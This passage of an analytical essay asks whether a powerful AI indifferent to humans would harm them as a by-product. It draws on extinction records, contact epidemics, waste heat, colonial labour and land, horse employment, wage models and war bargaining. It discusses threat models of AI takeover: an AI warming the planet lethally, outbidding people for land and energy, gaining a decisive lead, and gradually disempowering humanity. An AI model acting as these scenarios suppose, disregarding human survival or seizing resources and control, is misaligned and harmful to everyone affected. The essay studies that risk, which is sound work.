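Kristen Saban and John Wiens, of the University of Arizona, studied 912 species of plants and animals that went extinct over the past 500 years. *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025) reports that invasive species were the most frequent cause of extinction on islands and that habitat loss was the most important cause on continents. Many island species seem to have died out because of the rats, pigs and goats that people brought. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) reports that nearly two-thirds of the 912 species lived only on islands and that three-quarters of the continental losses were in rivers and lakes, whose inhabitants, like those of islands, cannot easily leave.

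People hunted some species to extinction, but most of the extinctions they caused did not require anyone to want the species dead. In many cases, people did not do the killing themselves. When a ship's crew let rats ashore, the rats kept killing native animals after the ship had left, and the crew could not have stopped them even if they had come back and tried.

Introduced predators are far more likely than introduced competitors to drive a native species extinct, according to *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species*, which lists invasive species as one of the causes of 261 of 782 animal extinctions and 39 of 153 plant extinctions. The New York Times reported in 2008 that the ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines had found the same pattern. In their analysis, introduced predators such as foxes, cats and rats caused four-fifths of the extinctions, and there was little sign that competition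 from newcomers had caused any. Another ecologist, Mark Davis, had reached a similar conclusion in 2003.

Sax's explanation is that "if you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives". A competitor, by contrast, usually has the advantage only in some places or seasons, and the loser can survive elsewhere. A predator that eats many kinds of prey also doesn't starve when one of them becomes rare. Rats can live on seeds and scraps while they eat the last eggs of a ground-nesting bird, much as grain kept the fishing party's numbers up in the earlier example.

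Native plants have mostly survived the arrival of competitors. Sax and Gaines found that foreign plants had established themselves at a steady pace on six islands and island chains, with no sign that the islands were full. Matthews, Sayol and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergent patterns of island biodiversity in the Anthropocene* that Hawaii now has more than 1,400 naturalised foreign plant species, about as many as its original flora. Over the same period, Hawaii lost about 70% of its native land birds.

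Where a species lives also affects its risk of extinction. Zhang and colleagues compared 7,569 species of land vertebrates found only on islands to about 24,000 other species. Since 1500, 3.1% of the island species have gone extinct, compared with 0.3% of the rest. Among the island species, those with small ranges and few types of habitat were most at risk. The true losses on islands are higher, because many species vanished before anyone described them. For birds alone, Matthews and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 750 unrecorded extinctions on islands, about one and a half times the number on record.

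By these standards humans look fairly safe, since they live on every continent and can eat almost anything. But a wide range protects a species only from threats that cannot reach all of it, such as rats that could not reach every forest on a continent. An AI that changed the atmosphere would affect every place where people live.

Fairly few whole genera (groups of closely related species) have also been lost so far. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, counted 102 that have disappeared in 500 years, most of them mammals or birds. In the larger study of species, extinctions of plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago and have since declined.

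The slowdown in extinctions does not show that an indifferent party would do as little damage, because humans care somewhat about other species. Wiens gives conservation as one reason for the slowdown, and Mongabay cites a review of 665 conservation trials in which two-thirds of the measures helped wildlife or slowed its decline. Mongabay also suggests that extinctions slowed because people had already reached the most vulnerable places. Only about 7.5% of known plant and animal species have been formally assessed.

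Saban and Wiens warn against projecting past extinctions forward at all. They found that a group's past losses are a weak guide to its current risk, because rats on islands did most of the earlier damage, while habitat destruction on continents is now the main threat. The same caution applies to AI, whose by-products may have little in common with those that caused past extinctions.

### Losses that may still be coming

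Some ecologists object that competition looks harmless only because it causes extinctions slowly. The wolf snail eliminated its prey species in ten years, so those extinctions appear in a 500-year record. If a weed needs 500 years to eliminate a native flower, the same record would not show the extinction, even if the flower had no chance of surviving.

*Plant invasions and extinction debts* (2013) describes how invading plants could slowly drive native plants extinct. The invaders shrink the patches where native plants can still grow, so the natives in each patch produce fewer seeds and die out more often. The invaders also make it harder for seeds to cross the ground between patches, so an empty patch is less likely to fill again. Even where extinction is certain, it can take hundreds of years, and in many parts of the world the invaders have not been there that long.

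Downey and Richardson (2016), in *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions*, accept that no native plant extinction is entirely or directly due to an invading plant. They argue that extinction is a poor measure of harm, because a plant species is extinct only when its last seed is dead, and some seeds may survive in the soil for more than 400 years. They propose tracking the earlier stages instead, from a shrinking population, through the loss of whole populations, to survival only in cultivation. Many native plants have already reached some of these stages. At a New Zealand site, 24% of the native plant species could not be found again after a climbing vine had been spreading there for 26 years. The losses included 37% of the non-woody plants but none of the tall trees, as expected if long-lived species take longer to disappear.

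The idea is difficult to test because ecologists who think competition is harmless and those who think it causes extinctions slowly both expect few extinctions over the next century or two. The best evidence for delayed losses comes from damaged habitats, where the cause is easier to date. *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels* compares 147 remnants of European grassland. The number of long-lived specialist plant species in each remnant matched the past landscape better than the present one, which suggests that some of these species will eventually die out there. Short-lived butterflies showed no such lag over about 40 years, apparently because the species that were going to disappear had already done so.

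So the lack of extinctions from competition is good evidence that competition seldom causes extinction quickly, but only weak evidence that it seldom causes extinction at all. People would probably be slow to show the effects too. *Multiscale Threats Shape the Occurrence Dynamics of a Threatened Aquatic Salamander* lists traits that make an extinction debt, or delayed extinction, more likely. People have three of them: large size, long lives and long generations. But the paper also lists rarity and dependence on one narrow habitat, which do not apply to people.

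### A base rate for newly capable species

Some forecasters have tried to estimate a probability from this record using reference classes, which are sets of past cases similar enough to a new one that their average can serve as a first guess. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collects several for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. One uses cases where a species arrived that was much more capable than those already there, to estimate the share of other species it drives to extinction over fifty years.

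The estimates run from 0 to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.69%. They include the share of large animals that disappeared soon after people arrived, projections of future mammal extinctions, and the effect of introduced mammals on island birds. Some versions correct for humans being exceptional, since most newly evolved species cause no such extinctions.

The result depends heavily on the kind of average used. The 6.69% figure is an ordinary mean, which a few high estimates can pull up. Freitas-Groff also gives a geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates together and takes a root, giving very low estimates much more influence. For example, the ordinary mean of 0.1% and 10% is about 5%, while their geometric mean is 1%. The geometric mean of the actual estimates is 0.524%, about a thirteenth of the ordinary mean. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff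 replaces zeros with the next-lowest value, and the result then depends on how low that value is. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that the weights are also a matter of judgment and calls the whole exercise rough and non-academic.

Even a firm figure would be hard to apply to humans. If a new species eliminates 6.69% of the others, humans face a 6.69% risk only if they resemble an average species. They are more widespread than most, which should lower their risk. But they are also large, reproduce slowly and have resources that an AI might want, which makes them more like the large animals that disappeared than like an average species.

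The exercise is more useful for comparing outcomes. Across all the reference classes, the average chance of human extinction by 2070 is between about 0.03% and 4%, while the average share of humanity's present resources that AGI would control is between 16% and 26%. In these data, losing control of much of the world is far more typical than dying out. Freitas-Groff also observes that the forecast gets worse the more weight one gives to what humans have done to animals.

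### Epidemics after contact

The largest known case of by-product harm between human groups is the spread of European diseases in the Americas. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 60 million people lived there in 1492, and that the population had fallen by about 90% by 1600. Many of the dead had never seen a European, and most of the people who carried smallpox and measles across the Atlantic did not know how the diseases spread.

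Genetic evidence also points to a collapse. *Population Histories and Genomic Diversity of South American Natives* estimates that effective population size, roughly the number of breeding individuals that would account for the variety in a group's DNA, fell by 90% on average over the last 20 generations. The fall was 59% on the Pacific coast of South America and more than 99% among some peoples in Mexico. The average matches Koch's figure partly by luck, because effective population size can fall by more or less than the number of people does.

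Better records exist for the Amazon, where first contacts have continued into recent times. In *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015) compiled data on 117 epidemics that struck 59 societies between 1875 and 2008 and caused more than 11,000 deaths. Measles, influenza and malaria caused three-quarters of those deaths. The median epidemic killed 18% of the population, but the toll ranged from under 1% to 97%. Four median epidemics without recovery in between would leave 45% of a population alive.

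*Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) examined censuses of 238 Indigenous populations in Brazil. All of them had suffered heavy losses during and shortly after contact, but most were growing again within ten years, so they met coexistence theory's criterion of increasing from low numbers. Death rates fell over the period studied, and also fell the longer a society had been in peaceful contact. However, peoples that contact destroyed completely have no later census and are missing from the sample, so the finding applies only to peoples who still exist.

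The number of deaths after contact depends heavily on what outsiders do next. *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* argues that a contact team can keep deaths low if it supplies both medical treatment and food for long enough, and that a group that stays above about 30 to 50 people then has a reasonable chance of surviving. Influenza kills more people when everyone in a village is ill at once and nobody can fetch water or cook. A visitor who means no harm but passes on the virus and leaves may therefore cause many more deaths than one who stays to nurse the sick.

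Historians and anthropologists disagree about how much of the collapse was a by-product. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* describes two hypotheses. The more widely accepted "virgin soil" hypothesis holds that Indigenous Americans were innately more susceptible to these diseases because they had no evolutionary history with them. The "Black Legend" hypothesis puts more weight on wars, killings, falling birth rates, ruined infrastructure and poor sanitation, with disease as one cause among several. The main evidence for the virgin soil hypothesis is accounts by eyewitnesses to the epidemics, who could identify a disease only from its symptoms.

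*Afro-Indigenous Cosmographies of Mobility* describes how, in the late eighteenth century, Portuguese colonisers in what is now the Brazilian state of Roraima put people from different groups into settlements controlled by soldiers, where epidemics killed many of them. Survivors rebelled against forced labour and fled, and the Portuguese sent some of those they recaptured to work in distant parts of the Amazon. Disease and mistreatment are hard to separate as causes of the deaths, because soldiers had crowded the victims together and exhausted them.

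Similar doubts apply to the figures for particular peoples. *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil* reports that the Nambikwara lost 90% of their population between 1948 and 1956, and the Karajá 75% between 1940 and 1956. It attributes these losses to disease but treats the epidemics as part of a genocidal process.

It may be a mistake to attribute each death to either disease or coercion. Suppose measles would kill 20% of a people who had food and nursing, but kills 50% of them in a forced settlement. Of every 100 people in the settlement, 50 die. All 50 would have survived without measles, and 30 of them would also have survived if they had been free. Those 30 deaths required both causes, so a historian can truthfully blame disease for all 50 deaths and coercion for 30 of them.

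Disease alone could clearly be devastating, since epidemics sometimes reached people before colonists did. But the quick recoveries in Brazil suggest that a people can often survive a single shock if they can still feed themselves and raise children. Survival was much harder where colonists also deliberately took the land. The case is therefore better evidence that indifference can kill on an enormous scale than that indifference alone wipes out a people.

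### Waste heat

Some by-products, unlike epidemics, keep growing as long as the activity that causes them grows. Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat, however efficient the machine is. Human industry produces too little of this heat to warm the planet much, but a much larger economy could make the Earth lethally hot even if it emitted no greenhouse gases.

The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface and over day and night. The total is about 120,000 trillion watts, roughly 6,000 times the 20 trillion watts that people now use. To stay at a steady temperature, the planet must radiate the same amount back into space. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), and 238 watts per square metre corresponds to 255 K, or −18°C.

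The ground is warmer than this, about 15°C on average, because greenhouse gases trap heat near the surface. Now suppose that industry releases as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the sun. The planet has to radiate twice as much, so its radiating temperature rises to

255 × 2^(1/4) ≈ 303 K

This is an increase of 48 degrees. If the surface warmed by the same amount, its average temperature would be above 60°C. The real figure would probably be higher, because warmer oceans put more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, into the air. Very few people could survive this without sealed and cooled shelters, and crops would fail everywhere.

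Steady growth in energy use would raise the radiating temperature sooner than one might expect. The table shows how much energy use would have to increase to produce a given rise, and how long that would take from today's level.

| Rise in temperature | Energy use compared with today | Time at 3% growth a year | Time if use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 95 times | 154 years | 6.6 years |
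| 3 degrees | 290 times | 192 years | 8.2 years |
| 10 degrees | 1,000 times | 234 years | 10 years |
| 48 degrees | 6,000 times | 294 years | 12.6 years |

At 3% growth a year, people would have well over a century between the first degree of warming and the last row of the table. With yearly doubling, they would have six years, plus however long the oceans delayed the warming by absorbing some of the heat. An economy that doubled every year would need factories that could build more factories with little human labour, which many people expect very advanced AI to make possible.

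The harm also depends on the energy source. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, so they add little heat, but enough of them would leave no light for crops. Nuclear fusion adds new heat, and so does sunlight that satellites collect in space and beam down. An AI could avoid the problem by moving its industry off the planet, where the heat would escape harmlessly. It might do this for its own reasons, since cooling computers is harder on a hot planet. But chips can run at temperatures that would kill a person, so an indifferent AI that limited the heat only to protect its machines could let the planet get much hotter than people can survive.

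Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth liveable would delay an AI economy by closer to a month than a year. That delay would matter very little to AI systems as a whole, but Christiano thinks an AI at war with another might refuse to wait even a few days, because the one that grows faster could end up with most of the resources. Soares doubts that such wars would last long, and expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly. The winner could then slow down without risking its lead, but it would have no reason to do so if it were truly indifferent to human survival.

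## Whether the strong gain from the weak being alive

A powerful party that is indifferent to a weaker one may spare it because it profits from keeping it alive. About 1.5 billion cattle are alive today because people want milk, meat and leather. The aurochs, the wild ox from which people bred cattle, died out in Poland in 1627 after centuries of hunting and shrinking pasture. Farmers earned money from living cattle every year, but they earned more by using the aurochs' land than they could from the animals living on it.

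A strong party that cares only about its own gain makes the same comparison. Let Y be what living neighbours yield it in a year, minus what it spends managing them, and let L be what the same land and materials would yield if the neighbours were gone. The strong party gains by keeping them if Y is larger than L. Removing them also takes resources, which favours keeping them when Y and L are close. Y includes only what the strong party gets from the weak, so it leaves out the value the weak place on their own lives, however great.

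### A ruler who lives off taxes

Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s, taxed people heavily, yet most of them apparently preferred this to the raids of roving bandits. Olson (1993) explains why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. A roving bandit takes everything, since the next bandit will take whatever is left. One who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect again next year, and collects more if people still have a reason to work.

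McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, call this an "encompassing" stake. The ruler in effect owns a share of everything the subjects produce, and so loses when they produce less. A simple case shows how far this restrains the ruler. Suppose the subjects produce 1 when nobody taxes them and 1 − t when the ruler takes a share t, because people work less when they keep less. The ruler's revenue is

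t(1 − t)

A tax of 40% brings in 0.24, a tax of 50% brings in 0.25, and a tax of 60% brings in 0.24, so the ruler stops at 50%. At that rate, output falls to 0.5 and the subjects keep 0.25, a quarter of what they would have if they could work in peace and pay no tax.

The ruler also has a reason to spend money on the subjects. A ruler who receives half of any extra output gains from a dam or a road if each coin spent on it adds more than two coins to output. Keeping the subjects alive can cost even less. If they need 0.3 to feed themselves, lowering the tax from 50% to 45% leaves them just over that amount and reduces revenue by 1%, a loss that a ruler who meant to collect taxes for decades would accept.

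A ruling group takes less if it also earns income in the economy it taxes. In the same example, a majority that earns a third of all after-tax income does best with a tax of 25%, and one that earns half or more does best with no tax. McGuire and Olson prove a general version of this result. A strong party whose own income comes from somewhere else doesn't have this reason to take less from the weak.

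### When the restraint fails

A ruler who expects to lose power soon has the same incentive as a passing bandit to take everything. Suppose the ruler could seize the subjects' seed, animals and tools and sell them for 3, after which the subjects would produce nothing. A secure ruler who discounts future income by 5% a year values the yearly revenue of 0.25 at 0.25 / 0.05 = 5, and so gains more by not seizing. If the ruler also has a 20% chance of being overthrown each year, the subjects are just as productive, but the revenue is worth only about 0.25 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 1 to the ruler, who now gains more by seizing.

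The restraint also fails when another use of the land becomes more profitable for the ruler. Suppose sheep on empty land would bring the ruler 0.4 a year, which is less than the 0.5 the subjects produce but more than the 0.25 the ruler collects in taxes. If clearing the land costs 1, the extra 0.15 a year is worth 3 to the secure ruler and only 0.6 to the insecure one, so only the secure ruler clears it. Planning far ahead therefore makes a strong party less dangerous to the weak while taxing them is the most profitable use of the land, but more dangerous once another use brings in more.

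Olson compares the settled ruler to a rancher, who protects and waters the cattle, rather than to a wolf. But ranchers also sell their herds when growing wheat is more profitable. Olson adds that hunter-gatherer bands have little reason to subjugate one another, because a captive produces too little surplus to support a guard. Such bands may therefore escape slavery, but they also have little to offer a newcomer who wants their land.

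### Colonies that wanted land and colonies that wanted labour

The historian Patrick Wolfe made a similar comparison central to the study of colonialism. His *Settler Colonialism and the Transformation of Anthropology* (1999) distinguishes colonies that lived mainly off native labour from settler colonies, which wanted the land. Colonists of the first kind needed native people, whereas settlers needed to get rid of them, by killing, moving or absorbing them. Wolfe thought this aim went on shaping a settler colony long after the first invasion.

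Tasmania was clearly a settler colony in this sense. When the British arrived in 1803, perhaps 3,000 to 7,000 Aboriginal people lived there by hunting and gathering, so there was no harvest to tax. The colonists had little use for their labour either, because Britain sent more than 70,000 convicts to the island over the next fifty years. The colonists wanted grassland for sheep. After a war in the 1820s, the government moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where most soon died, and by 1847 only 47 were left.

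Some Aboriginal women lived elsewhere in Bass Strait, with sealers who had abducted or bartered for them. The sealers often treated them brutally but depended on their skill at hunting seals and seabirds. The sealers also had children with the women, so the women's usefulness was not their only protection. Many of the roughly 30,000 people in Tasmania who identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in the 2021 census descend from these families.

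In New Spain, the Spanish territory centred on Mexico, the conquerors found millions of farmers who already paid tribute to Aztec rulers. Under a system called the encomienda, the Crown granted colonists the tribute and labour of particular towns. The colonists' income depended on these people, yet the population collapsed. The historians Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah estimated that 25 million people lived in central Mexico in 1519, while lower estimates are nearer 5 million. About 1 million remained by the early seventeenth century, a loss of between 80% and 96%.

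Epidemics caused many of the deaths, but colonists also worked people to death, which can be profitable even for someone who lives off their labour. Suppose a labourer who gets enough food and rest yields a profit of 2 a year for 20 years, while an overworked one yields 6 a year and dies after 4. The first brings in 40 and the second 24, so decent treatment is more profitable. But a colonist whose grant runs out after five years gets only 10 from the first and 24 from the second. And a colonist who can replace each dead labourer for 5 makes 100 over 20 years by working five of them to death, one after another.

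Colonists in Spanish America often faced one or both of these temptations. They could not sell their encomiendas or count on their heirs keeping them indefinitely. In *Encomienda or Slavery?* (1995), the economist Timothy Yeager argued that this encouraged them to overwork people with little regard for how many survived. On Hispaniola, where the Spanish mined gold before they reached Mexico, officials counted about 26,000 Indigenous people in 1514. By the middle of the century only a few hundred remained, and colonists had raided the Bahamas for people to replace those lost.

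The Crown expected to collect tribute indefinitely, and it tried harder to keep people alive. Its New Laws of 1542, which missionaries had also pressed for, banned the enslavement of Indigenous people. The laws would also have phased out the encomienda, but the Crown gave way on this after colonists resisted. The Indigenous population eventually recovered, reaching about 3.7 million in New Spain by 1810.

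Usefulness does not by itself explain why the people of New Spain survived and most of the Tasmanians died, because New Spain started with about a thousand times as many people. If 10 million people had suffered the 99% loss that Tasmania did, 100,000 would still have been left, many times more than had ever lived in Tasmania. Usefulness probably helped New Spain's population recover more than it reduced the collapse, and the recovery also had other causes, such as growing resistance to disease.

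Historians also object to the distinction itself, because many colonists wanted both land and labour. Robin D. G. Kelley made this objection in *The Rest of Us* (2017), with South Africa as the main example. Settlers there took most of the land and then relied on Africans to work it and to dig the mines. In northern Australia, too, cattle stations depended for decades on Aboriginal stockmen, whom they usually paid in rations or very low wages. After a 1966 ruling that the stockmen should receive equal wages, many stations dismissed them, and their families had to leave.

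In 2019 the historian Shino Konishi discussed another complaint, that a theory built around elimination leaves too little room for Indigenous people's own actions and makes their disappearance look inevitable. These objections are stronger against sorting whole colonies into two types than against comparing Y with L, since both figures can differ between districts and can change within a few years, as they did for the stockmen.

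### Comparative advantage

Some people expect even a vastly superior AI to gain from trading with humans. They rely on David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky, who thinks the principle will not save anyone, explains it in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

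| | Hours for 10 hot dogs | Hours for 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But Freedonia gives up 22.5 buns for every 10 hot dogs it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 15. If they trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each ends up with 30 buns and 30 hot dogs. Compared with making all of these itself, Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five.

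The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that both countries go on existing. Sylvania is better off with trade than without it, but its people could starve either way. The arithmetic also leaves out what Freedonia could gain by force. If taking Sylvania's farmland would save Freedonia two hours and trading would save only one, Freedonia gains more by taking the land. Yudkowsky observes that Europeans in the Americas faced this choice, and did not necessarily gain more from the inhabitants' labour than from their land.

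People use sunlight, land and metals to stay alive, and a superintelligence could use those resources itself. Trade alone would give it a reason to keep people alive only if they could turn the resources into something it valued more than anything it could make from them. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. His conclusion follows if the AI is better at using every resource and can take whatever it likes, but the effort and resources needed to take them could change the answer.

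### What happened to working horses

Horses also had a comparative advantage over machines, and for a long time new machines created more work for them. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how railways nearly wiped out long-distance coaches. Between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But goods and passengers still had to reach the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

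Engines small enough for cars and tractors then replaced horses in nearly every job. The number of horses in the United States had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960. Suppose that in a day a horse can plough 1 acre or move goods 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or move goods 50 ton-miles. In the time each takes to plough an acre, the horse could move goods 5 ton-miles and the tractor 10. If the farmer keeps the horse, it should therefore plough, which frees the tractor for 10 more ton-miles a day. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than it costs to keep the horse, the farmer does better without it.

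Horse numbers fell even though hay became cheaper, because horses also needed stables, vets and the farmer's time. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it. Most horses did not go straight to the slaughterhouse. Federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6% of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940. Many farmers kept old animals they were fond of but did not replace them, so their affection only slowed the decline.

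People differ from horses in ways that could keep their work valuable. Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, argues in *What about the horses* (2025) that engines beat horses by a similar margin at every task, whereas AI will be much further ahead at some human tasks than at others, which leaves people more room to specialise. People can also use new tools, unlike horses, which could not drive tractors. And people own the AI systems and will spend some of the proceeds on things that other people make.

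Readers replied that engines' advantage over horses varied from task to task. Horses find their own fuel, heal themselves and can be trained for new tasks, but engines replaced them anyway because factories could build engines faster than horses could breed, and AIs can be copied even faster. One reader compared the roughly 100 watts a human body needs to a minimum wage, and asked what happens when a better worker runs on 10 watts. Tabarrok's point about ownership holds up better against these replies than the other points do, but it assumes that people still control the AI.

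### Wages beside advanced AI

Some economists argue that people could earn a good living even if AI could do every job. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) argues that computing power will always be limited, so a person who does a job frees computing power for something else. If replacing an accountant would take computers that could otherwise produce $80,000 worth of goods a year, the accountant can still earn about $80,000. In Restrepo's model, wages settle at or below the value of the computing power needed to copy a person's work. Workers as a group still earn at least as much in the model as they did before AI, because otherwise they could do better by moving to a zone without AI and producing what they used to.

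Restrepo acknowledges that this argument breaks down if production also needs other scarce things. People in the zone would need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, builds on this possibility. In a standard model of production, if land receives a share c of income and both workers and machines multiply by m while technology stands still, wages change by a factor of

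m^(−c)

If land's share is 10%, a thousandfold expansion cuts wages in half and a millionfold expansion cuts them to a quarter. In the past, wages could not stay below the cost of food, because workers would die and the labour shortage would push pay back up. AI that could do all the same work would remove that floor, since its upkeep might cost less than food. Better technology could raise wages faster than crowding lowers them, and Barnett expects this to happen for some years, but technology cannot improve forever. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance that they will within 100.

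In newer models, the result depends heavily on the kind of work people do. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whom AI can replace lose pay during the transition, and then their wages rise again in step with the economy, while workers whose work complements AI gain throughout. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) describes a case that is worse for workers, in which people sort themselves by comparative advantage. Those who are good at coordinating others move into teams of AI workers and keep their jobs, those who are good at production drop out of work, and the wages of both groups fall. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI raises wages but lowers the share of national income that goes to workers.

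Wages can also be misleading if they rise before they fall. In the talk *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek expects pay to improve until automation passes some threshold and then collapse. If he is right, good wages in the first years of advanced AI would be little evidence of what comes later, just as the boom in horse-drawn transport was no sign that tractors would replace horses.

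Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, doubt that workers will end up better off. Restrepo compares full automation with none, but work today is already partly automated, and further automation could hurt workers. The owners of AI might also gain enough political power to pay workers less than they contribute. They also suggest, however, that AI could remain too expensive for many tasks for a long time. They cite a score of 16%, then the best on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules. Later systems have scored far higher, so that evidence is out of date.

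People would not necessarily starve if wages collapsed. In *Life after work*, published by a company that aims to automate work, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that most people would become much richer because they would have income from investments and other sources besides wages. Pensioners already live this way, but their safety depends on other people respecting their claims to money they no longer earn. Property rights, rather than usefulness to others, therefore explain their safety.

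Restrepo's own model has a similar implication, even though wages in it stay high. If a human brain does the work of at most 10^18 calculations a second, 8 billion people are equivalent to at most about 10^28. Restrepo cites an estimate that total computing power could reach 10^54 in the long run. Workers would then contribute less than one part in 10^25 of what the economy produces. Each might earn more than today, but losing all of them would barely reduce the AI economy's output, and any use of their land that raised output by that fraction would be worth more than their labour.

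### Institutions that need people

Large institutions such as states and markets may also treat people well partly because they depend on people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove this dependence without a sudden takeover. People steer institutions openly by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers, so an institution that treats people badly enough stops working. The paper argues that we rarely notice this influence because we have never seen it disappear.

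The process they describe can happen without any AI wanting to harm anyone. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses business to one that lets faster AI systems decide. People then earn less, so companies have less reason to make what people want. The government comes to rely on taxes from AI companies instead of taxes on wages, so it has less to gain from educating its citizens or keeping them healthy. It can also use AI to replace soldiers and police officers, who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Each change makes the next harder to resist, because companies that profit from AI can spend that money to influence laws and public opinion.

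Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways this could end. People might live comfortably but have little say in what happens, or they might lose access to basic necessities as AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The second outcome would take much more to bring about than the first. A government can ignore its citizens' opinions for decades without letting them starve, and feeding them takes a smaller share of the economy as the economy grows.

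*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. That assumption can fail because people who are losing their jobs and influence still run the power stations and chip factories early on, and could strike or vote for restrictions. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that countries that slow down fall behind their rivals. Whether people act in time therefore depends partly on whether governments can agree to slow down together. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, sees some risk that even AI under human control will concentrate the economy so heavily that democratic institutions break.

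### States that live on oil

Governments that sell oil or minerals can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much. Political scientists call them rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues cite them as present-day examples of governments that need their people less. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, such states should treat their citizens worse than other states of similar wealth.

The evidence on democracy partly supports this. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that countries more reliant on oil exports were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that these countries might have been undemocratic anyway. They followed countries over time, some from before their first oil discoveries, and found no general tendency for resource income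 to make governments more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies had kept much of the money until governments nationalised the oil in the 1970s, and that oil made a transition to democracy less likely after that.

If Andersen and Ross are right that what matters is who collects the income, AI revenue that went straight to a government would be more worrying than the same revenue spread among millions of shareholders. The order of events may also matter. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in the North Sea, and it remained one.

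Living standards vary even more than political rights. Around 2008, oil had raised average income in Equatorial Guinea to that of some poorer European Union members, yet roughly one child in ten died before the age of five. Kuwait gives its citizens free health care and schooling, and they live about as long as people in many rich democracies. Neither government depends much on taxing its people. A government that doesn't need its citizens' money can neglect them, but it doesn't always.

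None of these states is a full test of what AI might do. They still need people to guard the palace and run the ministries, and their rulers have relatives and allies among the citizens. A state that had automated its army as well as its economy would face less pressure than any oil monarchy has.

The Gulf states show that a group can be useful to the powerful and still be treated badly. In Qatar, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, but they have few political rights, and many have lived in crowded camps on low pay. Qatari citizens receive far more from the state, though they do much less of the work. The government could hardly manage without the foreigners as a group, but it can replace any one of them. Citizens fare better because they belong to the community the state exists to serve and because the rulers need their loyalty.

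## Costs of conquest, promises and rivals

A powerful party may leave a weaker one alone, even if it wants the weaker one's land, because it would lose too much in taking it. War brings losses for the winner too, so both sides can usually gain from a deal. Political scientists have worked out how much such a deal can leave the weaker party and why it often fails.

### The bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two people who can either agree on how to divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each person $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

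The same reasoning works when one side is far stronger. Let everything in dispute be worth 1, let q be the weak party's chance of winning a war, and let C be what the war would cost the strong. By fighting, the strong can expect

1 − q − C

A deal that leaves the weak a share x gives the strong 1 − x, so the strong prefer the deal if

x < q + C

The weak can expect q − c from a war, where c is what they lose by fighting, so they prefer any deal that leaves them more. The bargaining range runs from a share of q − c to q + C.

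If the weak have a 1% chance of winning and war would cost the strong 3% of what is at stake, the strong gain nothing by fighting instead of accepting a deal that leaves the weak 4% or less. If the weak lose that 1% chance, the limit only falls to 3%, all of it due to the cost of war. A party with no hope of winning can therefore be nearly as safe as one with a slight hope, provided that conquering it is still costly. If conquest costs the strong nothing as well, the limit is zero.

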